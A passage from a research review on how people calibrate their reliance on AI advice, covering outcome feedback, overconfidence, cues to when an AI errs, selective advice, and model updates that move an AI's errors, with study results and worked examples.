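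The averages suggest why participants learned so little from the outcomes. Over 60 cases, a typical participant disagreed with the equation about 12 times and was right in 3 of those cases. Always following the equation would have raised their score from 39 to about 45. But they made 21 errors in total, and the equation made the same mistake in 12 of them. Someone who sees only whether each answer was right or wrong, and is usually right, can't easily notice that the other nine errors came from disagreeing with the equation.

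Sieck and Arkes then tried stronger kinds of feedback. The table shows how often participants looked at the equation in the final cases.

| Experiment | Feedback during or after training | Looked at the equation without this feedback | With it | Effect on overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (114 people) | Correct answer after each case | 43% | 30% | None found |
| Second (148 people) | Graphs of accuracy and confidence | 33% | 38% | None found |
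| Second (148 people) | Regular questions about their record when they disagreed with the equation | 28% | 44% | None found |
| Third (75 people) | Graphs, then questions to answer from memory | 48% | 68% | Fell from 10 points to 6 |

The graphs in the second experiment came close to an ideal summary. One showed participants how accurate and confident they had been when they disagreed with the equation. Participants had to state whether this graph showed overconfidence, but the graphs had no clear effect. Sieck and Arkes suggest that participants may have dismissed the results as coming from an unusually hard set of cases, or ignored them.

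It worked better to ask participants, every 40 cases, whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. The question didn't require them to look at the equation, but it led them to do so often during training, and they kept doing so afterwards. Their confidence didn't fall, so familiarity with the equation may explain the change better than modesty does.

In the third experiment, participants saw a graph, then had to enter their accuracy and average confidence from memory and calculate how far to adjust their confidence. They could look at the graph again, but couldn't continue until their answers were right. They looked at the equation more often than the control group and agreed with it on 87% of cases instead of 78%. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 68%.

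This is the best evidence in the three experiments that correcting overconfidence increases the use of an aid, but the correction is hard to see in the final results. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, and overconfidence fell because accuracy rose. In a separate check without the equation, the exercise lowered confidence from about 75% to 71% and left accuracy about the same. Sieck and Arkes argue that participants' confidence in the main experiment probably rose again when they saw the equation's confidence, which averaged about 75%.

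The timing may also have helped. In the third experiment, participants learned how overconfident they were before they first had access to the equation, whereas in the second they had already mostly ignored it for 120 cases. The experiments don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of answering questions.

Even after this exercise, participants didn't look at the equation in about a third of the cases. When they disagreed with it, they were right about 20% of the time but thought they were right 54% of the time. The graphs had shown only their overall accuracy, because they hadn't yet been given the equation. People can learn that they are often wrong and still believe they know when to overrule an aid.

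### Correcting self-assessments in training

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and then answered again. After each set of six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

People who overestimated their scores on the first set switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated correctly. They also finished with lower accuracy, 45% against 61%. This fits the idea that overconfidence causes underreliance, but part of the link comes from the method, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score and so makes any given estimate more likely to be an overestimate.

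Between the two sets, about half of the participants completed a four-question tutorial. It showed them the correct answers and, where they had made a mistake, explained why their choice was wrong. The researchers then looked at people who had misjudged their first score:

| First estimate | Accuracy before the tutorial | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 46% | 51% |
| Too low | 73% | 55% |

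The average error in self-assessments also fell, from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The researchers conclude that the tutorial may have harmed people who had underrated themselves, perhaps by making them feel superior to the AI.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. Suppose everyone gets four questions out of six right on average and always guesses that they got four right. Those who happen to get all six right will count as having underrated themselves, and their average score on the next set will be four, with or without a tutorial. For the same reason, people chosen because they misjudged their first score will usually judge their second more accurately.

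Comparing people who had the tutorial with those who didn't avoids this problem. On the second set, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between the two groups. The tutorial also showed the AI giving wrong advice on two of four questions, a higher error rate than in the rest of the experiment, so it may have lowered participants' opinion of the AI as well as of themselves.

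*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports three studies on correcting people's self-confidence when they work with an AI. The first examined how the accuracy of people's self-confidence relates to how appropriately they rely on AI. The second compared three ways of making self-confidence more accurate. The third added such a correction to AI-assisted decisions and found both benefits and limitations.

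Asking users to reflect on their confidence doesn't seem to be enough to calibrate their reliance on AI advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces and found that this reflection did little to help users follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Users did better when the AI asked questions that prompted them to examine its suggestions, although they still tended to follow some wrong ones. Reflection may have helped so little because people who don't see their results have nothing to check their confidence against.

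### Rejecting an aid known to be better

Some people reject an aid even when they see that it performs better than they do. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. After each answer, they saw an automated detector's decision. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the detector had each made.

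The students then chose whether their reward would depend on their own decisions or the detector's. The reward was a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment, 67% of students did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

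Low expectations of machines don't explain these choices. Before the task, students in one of the experiments expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human advisor to make about 46. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports a similar contrast in three experiments with nearly 275 students: participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to underuse the automated aids. The researchers attribute this to an expectation that automation should be perfect.

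When students in one experiment explained their choices, 23% of them said that they trusted themselves more than the detector. Others felt that they should earn the reward by their own work, a type of reason given by about 17% of those with an automated aid and 44% of those with a human one. The stakes were also low. If a student was wrong on 20% of photographs and the detector on 10%, the student would lose an average of 50 cents by choosing their own decisions. Some may have accepted that loss to be judged on their own performance.

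Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three reasons why people make poor choices about automation. They may not realize they have a choice, they may misjudge which option is better, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. A summary of the user's and the AI's scores addresses misjudgment. Dzindolet and colleagues report that such feedback reduced underuse in a later experiment, whether students received it after every trial, at the end or both. Someone who knowingly chooses the worse option needs a different remedy, such as permission to adjust the AI's output. In Dietvorst's experiments, this permission made people more willing to use an imperfect model.

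Competition is another possible motive. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, studied what they call John Henry effects, after the railroad worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. They expected that people who had invested more in performing well without automation would resist it more strongly. If so, showing experienced professionals their scores next to an AI's could lead them to try to beat it. Comparing "you with the AI" to "you alone" might provoke less rivalry, but it would be less informative for someone like Ada, whose final score is higher than her unaided score even though she underuses the AI.

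### Reliance labels and dashboards

Designers could combine these ideas in a dashboard that shows users their record with the AI, or in a label after each case, such as "you rejected a correct recommendation". Researchers appear to have hardly tested the effect of either format separately from that of plain outcome feedback. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, users saw after each case whether they and the AI had been right. In the share-price experiment by Filiz and colleagues, students saw what they would have earned by always using the algorithm. Neither study compared this feedback with showing only the correct answer.

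If the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the correct answer are already on the screen, a label adds no facts. It could help only by saving effort, drawing attention or aiding memory. Users may need to do something with the information, because Sieck and Arkes's participants responded to a summary only when they had to work with its numbers.

Labels that appear only after mistakes could also push users toward the wrong level of reliance. Suppose the AI is right in 20 of 30 disagreements, as in the example with Ada and Ben, and that a user can't tell which ones. The user follows the AI a little more after each label for rejecting right advice and a little less, by the same amount, after each label for accepting wrong advice. If f is the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI, the two kinds of label balance when

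20 × (1 − f) = 10 × f

which gives f = 2/3. Ada would rise from 50% to about 67%, and Ben would fall from 80% to the same level. Both would end up matching probabilities and getting about 77 cases right in 100, when they could get 80 by always following the AI.

Labeling good decisions as well would change this. The user would then receive 20 labels in favor of the AI ("you were right to follow it" or "you should have followed it") and 10 against it, however often they followed it. If they reacted equally to each label, they would gradually move toward always following the AI, which is the best policy for someone who can't tell when the AI is right.

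An experiment could test this by showing every participant their first answer, the AI's advice and the correct answer. One group would see nothing else, a second would also see labels for mistakes, a third would see labels for all four results of a disagreement, and a fourth would see a summary of their own overrides after each block. The researchers would need to count how often each group follows right and wrong recommendations to find out whether any of these additions helps people use advice selectively.

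## Learning which cases to trust

To do better than either they or the AI would alone, as Cleo did in the earlier example, users need a cue. A cue is something they can see before deciding that indicates how likely the AI is to be right.

Suppose a dermatologist judges 70% of photographs correctly, whether they are sharp or blurred. Her AI judges 95% of sharp photographs correctly but only 50% of blurred ones.

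| Correct judgments | 200 sharp photographs | 100 blurred photographs | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | 140 | 70 | 210 (70%) |
| AI alone | 190 | 50 | 240 (80%) |
| AI on sharp, dermatologist on blurred | 190 | 70 | 260 (87%) |

To discover this policy, she has to notice whether each photograph is blurred, see the outcome, and record the AI's accuracy separately for sharp and blurred photographs. In 30 typical photographs, the AI would make about one error on the 20 sharp ones and five on the 10 blurred ones, which strongly suggests that it is less reliable on blurred ones. If she kept only one record, she would learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and would follow it on every photograph.

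It is much harder if she doesn't know that blur matters. Suppose each case also has ten yes-or-no features that are unrelated to the AI's errors, each present half the time. Any given feature has a 22% chance of taking the same value in at least five of the six errors. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 92%, so she would probably find a false pattern alongside the real one.

If the AI's errors have no visible pattern, seeing more outcomes won't help her predict them. She can still beat the AI if her own accuracy varies and she knows when it is high. Suppose she is right on 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, in equal numbers, and the AI is right on 80% of both. She would get 87.5% right by keeping her own answer on the easy cases and following the AI on the hard ones. The students who ignored an aid on easy images of moving dots were also using difficulty as a cue.

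### Simple and consistent errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which error patterns people can learn. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated production line with advice from an AI called Marvin. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could succeed only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In each round, they either accepted Marvin's recommendation or pressed a button to get the right answer, which earned them nothing. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so accepting paid off on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers saw the result of every decision.

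The researchers traced how one worker learned that Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. After an early loss, she began to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. She then learned to reject it on the blue ones, made a mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that color didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, even though each object had only three visible features and the rule had no exceptions.

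Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules (such as "red squares and small circles") instead of one, and when objects had more features. Exceptions to the rule also mattered:

| Marvin's error rate when the rule applied | Error rate otherwise | Did workers learn? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | Yes |
| 70% | 0% | Yes, but with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | Barely; about half chose the best action throughout |

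The payoffs may explain part of the last result. When Marvin made no errors outside the rule, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents a round. With a 15% error rate, the average gain was only 1 cent:

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1

A cautious worker who understood the pattern might still have pressed the button every time. Each group also had only 25 workers. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

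Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider how easily people can learn when an AI is wrong, even if this makes the AI slightly less accurate. In the example above, the dermatologist could reach 87% accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time. With an AI that is right on 85% of sharp photographs and 85% of blurred ones, she would reach only 85%, because her best strategy would be to follow it every time.

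*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) makes a similar recommendation, based partly on a study of AIs that played a battle game, in which researchers planted rules that made the AIs fail. One AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. People who understood the AI better were better at choosing when to use it and could work around its weakness, for example by luring enemies out of that corner. But some of them may just have been better players.

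### Explanations with and without outcomes

An explanation can also be a cue to whether the advice is right. Suppose an AI classifies beer reviews as positive or negative and highlights the words behind each decision. In one review, it highlights the enthusiastic opening but not the disappointed last sentence. A user who sees outcomes could learn that the AI is often wrong when its highlights miss an ending like this. Without outcomes, the user can't check which explanations go with right answers, and the highlighting may only make the advice more persuasive.

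Berger and colleagues looked for this pattern in their reanalysis of 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared the performance of people using the AI with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Their measure, Hedges' g, is this difference in standard deviations, so a negative value means that the combination did worse than its better member. The 74 studies supplied 370 such comparisons:

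| AI explanations | Outcome feedback | Comparisons | g | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17 |
| Yes | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.0 |
| No | No | 124 | −0.14 | −0.40 to 0.10 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 74 | −0.02 | −0.41 to 0.28 | 0.4 |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average, if the statistical model is right. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the true average differs from zero than if it is zero. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should end up about 94% sure that explanations without feedback were associated with a real loss, and about 80% sure that the average with both explanations and feedback differs from zero. The interval for that second average includes both losses and gains.

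The evidence for a difference is stronger between the two groups with explanations. Studies with feedback scored 0.60 higher, with an interval from 0 to 0.94 and a Bayes factor of 21. Without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which slightly favors no difference.

### Why the comparison doesn't settle the cause

These figures compare different studies, because none of the researchers randomly varied feedback. The 24 comparisons with both feedback and explanations come from at most five of the ten studies with feedback, so something else those five have in common could explain the result.

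One possibility is that the people and the AI were more evenly matched. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) deliberately chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Berger and colleagues classify all three of the paper's tasks as having feedback and explanations.

A person using AI advice can much more easily outscore both the AI and their own unaided judgment when the two are about equally accurate. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. They agree on the right answer in 64 cases out of 100 and disagree in 32. If the person settles 60% of the disagreements correctly, they score 83%, which is better than either alone. On the fake hotel reviews described earlier, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, the same skill at settling disagreements would give only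 74%. The real participants scored about 75%, well below the AI.

When Berger and colleagues adjusted for other differences between studies, the direction of the results didn't change. But with so few publications, such adjustments can't rule out every alternative explanation. The researchers also point out that their method could underestimate the benefit of feedback, because most studies average over all cases, including early ones that participants judged before they had learned anything. In three datasets with results for each case, participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

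The study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues also gives more direct evidence on explanations. Its 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw explanations. In every condition, participants working with the AI did better than both the AI alone and unaided people, but those with explanations did no better than those without them. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

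The coding by Berger and colleagues suggests that these participants all saw outcomes. If so, feedback wasn't enough to make explanations useful. But the confidence scores were already a cue to which cases to trust, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have helped people who had no other way to tell cases apart.

### The randomized test

Ahn and colleagues randomly varied both feedback and explanations in their dating experiments, which avoids comparing across different studies. They expected feedback to help most without explanations, the opposite of the pattern in the reanalysis, but found no clear interaction in either direction for reliance or accuracy. Feedback had about the same effect with or without explanations.

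This counts against the idea that explanations generally become useful once people see outcomes, but several features of the experiment made learning difficult. Participants made only ten scored predictions with the AI, so at 79% accuracy it would have made about two errors. The outcomes were also noisy, since a couple might decide against a second date for reasons nobody could have predicted. The explanations were bar charts of the facts behind the AI's predictions, and there is no evidence that particular charts tended to accompany its errors.

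The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. In the larger experiment, the result for general explanations was compatible with an extra reduction in error of up to 0.13 standard deviations. That figure refers to errors on single cases, which vary more than a participant's average over ten. If errors were independent from case to case, it would correspond to

0.13 × √10 ≈ 0.4

standard deviations of average performance. This isn't far below the difference of 0.60 in the reanalysis, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

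A better test would randomly vary feedback and explanations over a hundred or more cases, with an AI whose explanations look different when it is wrong. The researchers would track how often participants followed right and wrong recommendations as they gained experience.

### Showing where the AI is weak

Designers can also give users a cue based directly on the AI's errors. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Predictions* by training a second model on an AI's past mistakes. The AI predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, and the second model grouped those people by how often the AI was right about them. Users could see the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals" next to each prediction.

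The 272 participants each judged 40 people and learned after every decision whether they had been right. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

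Participants who saw outcomes and the AI's predictions, but no cue, did about as well as people without an AI. Those who saw the AI's confidence scored 3.5 points higher than those who saw only its predictions, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. They scored 81.5%, slightly above the AI's 80%, but the difference is too small to show that they beat the AI.

Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the cue gave a warning for four of them and was misleadingly high for the other four. Participants with either cue were less likely than those without one to follow the AI on the first four and more likely to follow it on the others. They used the cue as intended, but they had no second cue to show when it was misleading. Since everyone received feedback, the experiment measured the effect of adding a cue to feedback but could not measure the effect of the feedback itself.

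People also follow cues that contain almost no information. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and expressed high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven, this pattern was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. High or low confidence therefore correctly indicated whether the advice was right in just 8 of 15 cases, but participants still let it guide them.

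The procedure Fregosi and colleagues describe doesn't include showing participants the correct answers, so participants had little chance to discover this. In the dot-counting experiment described earlier, people who saw outcomes learned to discount overconfident scores, and some even learned to interpret reversed ones.

More detailed advice doesn't necessarily help people tell when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. With a richer interface, they followed more of its right recommendations (77% instead of 68%), but also more of its wrong ones (65% instead of 56%). Their ability to tell the two apart didn't improve noticeably (d′ was about 0.4 instead of 0.3).

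Another option is to describe the AI's weaknesses to people before they start using it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines this approach for language models and suggests that some descriptions of failures may be harder than others to apply to actual questions. The paper proposes judging the teaching by whether users can predict the model's errors, rather than by their accuracy when using it. Their accuracy could rise just because they followed the AI more often.

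### Advice only when it is likely to help

An organization can also have software choose the cases in which people see advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to judge 50 defendants each, estimating the risk that a defendant released before trial would miss court or be rearrested. After each first estimate, a program predicted whether an algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the participant's, and showed it only if so. Noti and Chen had trained the program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment.

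They compared this with never showing the algorithm's estimate, always showing it, showing it at random, and showing it exactly when it was closer to the truth. The last option required knowing what each defendant later did, so it shows how much a perfect program could achieve. The score is 1 minus the average squared error.

| When participants saw advice | Share of cases with advice | Score | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
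|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | 52% |
| At random | 25% | 0.755 | 57% |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 58% |
| When the program expected it to help | 37% | 0.781 | 62% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 39% | 0.825 | 61% |

Participants given selective advice did better than those who always saw advice, but slightly worse than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. They beat the algorithm on a measure based on absolute error, but that measure rewards exaggerated estimates. With perfect selection, participants clearly beat the algorithm on both measures.

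Participants also responded more strongly to occasional advice. They moved 81% of the way to the algorithm's estimate on average when the program selected the cases, compared with 32% when they always saw advice. But they also moved 77% of the way when advice appeared at random, so the quality of the advice wasn't the main reason for the stronger response. Noti and Chen suggest that people may get used to constant advice and start to ignore it.

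The last column of the table suggests that participants learned something from the advice. With the program or perfect selection, their first estimates also improved relative to the algorithm's as they went along. But these estimates got only slightly closer to what the defendants had done. Participants never saw those outcomes, so they could learn only from the algorithm's estimates. Copying the algorithm's typical estimates would also produce more ties, which count as "at least as accurate".

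People who copy an algorithm's estimates can lose knowledge that those estimates don't reflect. Participants without advice gave 10.5% of defendants a 0% risk, and these estimates were more accurate than their other ones. The algorithm never gave a 0% risk, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving one. Those with selective advice still gave a 0% risk 11% of the time.

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem among medical students and other novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who trained with an AI became more accurate, but they shared more mistakes with one another than did novices who used the AI only during the diagnostic task. If people pick up an AI's mistakes along with its skills, they will be less likely to disagree with it when it is wrong.

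Selective advice can also keep users from learning about the algorithm's errors, because the program is designed to show its estimates only when they are better than the user's. But about a third of the estimates it displayed were no closer to the truth than the participant's own, and participants who weren't shown outcomes had no record from which to learn which ones to reject.

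## After the feedback stops or the AI changes

Experiments usually test people while they are still getting feedback, on the task they have practised and with the same AI. In everyday use, people may stop getting feedback, use the same AI for a different kind of work, or keep working after the developer has replaced the model. What they have learned may still apply after one of these changes but not after another. A dermatologist who has learned that her AI misjudges blurred photographs can use that knowledge without further feedback. It won't help her when the AI drafts a letter, and it will mislead her if an update makes the AI reliable on blurred photographs but unreliable on sharp ones.

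### The same task without feedback

Some people can apply what they learned about an AI's errors after the feedback ends, at least for a few minutes. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) reports an experiment in which online workers judged specially chosen examples, saw after each one how they and the AI had done, and then judged a random set of examples. About half of them had correctly worked out where the AI tended to go wrong, and their performance improved.

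Other training had no detectable effect after it ended. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) found no benefit from a training course on multiple-choice exam questions. The AI beat unaided people by about 20 percentage points, and people using it answered about 75% of the questions correctly with or without the course. In the juror experiments by Sieck and Arkes, getting feedback on 120 cases did not make people more willing to consult the equation in the next 60 cases, which had no feedback.

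These tests came immediately after the training. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions, which can't show whether effects last. Experiments that measure calibrated reliance days or weeks after the feedback ends are hard to find, if any exist.

The nearest evidence concerns a different skill, judging whether information is true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they did this with and without an AI's help. Their unaided accuracy on new items, measured after they had used the AI in the same session, declined from week to week. If people's own judgment weakens in this way, they should follow the AI more than before, but they may not notice the decline if they don't see outcomes.

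Calibration could also fade for a reason other than forgetting. After outcomes stop, users may go back to judging the AI by how often it agrees with them. In the earlier example, a user who was right 70% of the time agreed with a 90% accurate AI on only 66% of questions. Suppose feedback has taught this user the AI's true accuracy and then stops. If the user now counts each agreement as a success and each disagreement as a failure, with a learning rate of 0.05, their average estimate after 30 cases will be

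0.66 + 0.24 × 0.95^30 ≈ 0.71

The learning models predict that good calibration would turn into underreliance within a few dozen cases. An experiment could test this by withdrawing feedback and measuring reliance for another hundred cases.

### A different task with the same AI

Biswas and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI's accuracy afresh when they switch tasks. Participants did three tasks in a row: grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Those who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The AI's accuracy on travel planning was 60% whichever task came before it. But someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 85% of the time would start travel planning with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who finished grammar believing it was right 45% of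 the time.

Temperament could explain part of this link, because people with a stronger general tendency to trust automation gave higher opening estimates on every task. But when the researchers left participants' closing estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted the opening estimate on the next. Temperament is unlikely to explain that result, because the order of the tasks was random.

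Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That standard suits their experiment, in which they set each task's accuracy separately, but it is too strict for real systems, because an AI that is good at algebra is probably better than average at physics too. Carry-over does more harm when experience is slow to correct it, and most of the estimates that Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed didn't change after an outcome.

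The experiment measured beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy on each task. It doesn't show whether people also carry over cues for telling right advice from wrong, such as high confidence scores they have learned to discount. Carrying over such a cue would be more useful, but also more dangerous if it means something different in the new task.

### When the AI gets better or worse

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, then saw an automated aid's answer and could change their own. They never saw the correct answers. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

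Participants' stated trust stayed flat in both groups, but their behavior followed the aid's accuracy. The share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer rose by about 2 points per step in one group and fell by about 3 in the other. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

Participants may not have learned anything, even though this looks like learning without awareness. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, the user switches in 30% of cases where their first answer was right and 50% of cases where it was wrong, because people tend to feel less sure of wrong answers. With a 50% accurate aid, the user's first answer is right in most disagreements, and the user switches in 36% of all disagreements. With a perfect aid, the user's first answer is wrong in every disagreement, so the user switches in 50%.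 That 14-point rise is about as large as the changes Holland and colleagues observed, and it requires no change in the user's opinion of the aid.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) reports a nearly identical experiment, except that its 80 participants saw the correct answer after every image. Trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even as its accuracy fell to chance, which suggests that first impressions lasted.

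Holland and Neyedli infer that participants kept relying on the aid because their accuracy rose and fell with the aid's accuracy. But this would happen to anyone who followed a fixed share of the aid's advice. A user who is right 70% of the time and switches to the aid's answer in 40% of all disagreements will score 82% with a perfect aid and 62% with one that is right half the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether feedback helped people adjust their reliance.

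People did adjust in the experiment by Love and colleagues, where they saw outcomes and gave a machine less weight after it became erratic. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) also found adjustment in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a reanalysis of three experiments with 240 students. The students classified ships with an automated aid, saw the correct answer each time and estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. In some groups, the aid's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 cases without warning. Students' estimates moved toward the new accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. Asking for a probability after every case may draw more attention to recent results than asking about the statement "I can trust the automated system" every ten cases. The changes were also more abrupt than in Holland's experiments.

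Peters and Scharlau's study, in which the accuracy of image-classification advice fell from 90% to 45% and then recovered, is harder to interpret. Some participants were told whether they were right during practice without advice, but the researchers describe no feedback on images that came with advice. Participants' ability to tell the two kinds of image apart (d′) fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was poor, then returned to about 2.0. Peters and Scharlau had expected people to become better at rejecting wrong advice after the period of poor advice, but found no such improvement.

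The abstract of their article says that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but the results section and conclusion say the opposite. The main estimate for trust is positive, which means a rise under the stated coding, yet the researchers interpret it as a fall. Until they clarify this, the experiment is poor evidence for either claim.

### Long memories and short ones

People's slow adjustment makes sense if they judge an AI by its whole record. Suppose an AI has been right in 180 of 200 cases, and an unannounced update lowers its accuracy from 90% to 60%. A user who is right 75% of the time on their own should now stop deferring to it. How soon they stop depends on how much weight they give recent cases. The table compares a running average of all cases with the error-driven rule at a low and a high learning rate, both close to values that Strickland and colleagues estimated.

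| How the user learns | Estimate after one error by the old AI | Average estimate 20 cases after the update | Cases until the average estimate reaches 75% | Typical fluctuation if the AI stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 90% | 87% | 200 | 2 points |
| Learning rate 0.03 | 87% | 76% | 23 | 4 points |
| Learning rate 0.35 | 59% | 60% | 2 | 14 points |

With the running average, the user would keep deferring to a worse advisor for 200 cases. The high learning rate would make them react almost at once, but it would also make them abandon the old AI after a single error, even though it had not changed.

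In seven of the eight groups that Strickland and colleagues analyzed, the model that best fitted students' estimates was one in which a person tracks both a slow and a fast estimate. The person uses the slow one unless the two differ by more than some threshold, and then switches to the fast one. With the learning rates in the table and a threshold of 30 points, one error leaves the slow estimate at 87% and the fast one at 59%, so the person keeps the slow one. A second error in a row moves them to 85% and 38%, and the person switches. The chance that two given cases in a row are both errors is 1% when the AI is 90% accurate and 16% when it is 60% accurate, so two errors in a row are a fairly good sign that the AI has become less accurate.

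Individuals varied widely. Among students whose data clearly favored one model, a model with no learning fit best for 7% to 47%, depending on the group. A model that counts all past cases equally fit best for at most 9%.

### Updates that move the errors

An AI can become more accurate and still leave its users worse off. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned over a year to trust a 95% accurate AI's advice on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate AI that makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts the wrong advice.

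In the production-line game, the accuracy of the AI, Marvin, rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Workers earned more when the update only removed errors. When it introduced new errors, they did worse than workers whose AI hadn't changed, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

The game's payoffs (4 cents gained for accepting right advice, 16 lost for accepting wrong advice) show how large the initial damage can be. Suppose a worker has learned to reject Marvin's advice on exactly the 20 objects in 100 that it gets wrong, and doesn't yet know about the update:

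| Version of Marvin | Errors per 100 objects | Errors the worker accepts | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 0 | $3.20 |
| After fixing 5 of the 20 errors | 15 | 0 | $3.20 |
| After fixing all 20 and adding 15 new ones | 15 | 15 | $0.20 |

Once the worker has learned the new pattern, both updates are worth $3.40, so the loss is temporary if the worker sees outcomes. Otherwise, the worker may never discover the new pattern.

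Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. The harmful update in the table scores 65 ÷ 80, or 81%, so a fairly high score can come with a large loss. They also trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions on predicting reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. Scores ranged from 40% to 76%, although every retrained model was better overall.

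Developers can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during retraining for mistakes on cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues found that some compatibility was possible with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could require a real loss. The penalty treats all such mistakes alike, although users are harmed mainly by new errors where they had learned to trust the AI.

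Users can't be expected to notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to find matches for American Civil War portraits using face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and the software randomly used an old or a new model for each one. People said the model had changed in 57% of cases where it had and 62% of cases where it hadn't. They did rate the new model's results as more accurate, so they could see some difference in quality but couldn't tell what had caused it.

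The better model helped them only a little with the results they saw. They found 63% of the true matches displayed, compared with 56% with the old model, and were no better at avoiding false ones. The total benefit was larger because the new model also displayed more of the true matches.

### AI that changes every few months

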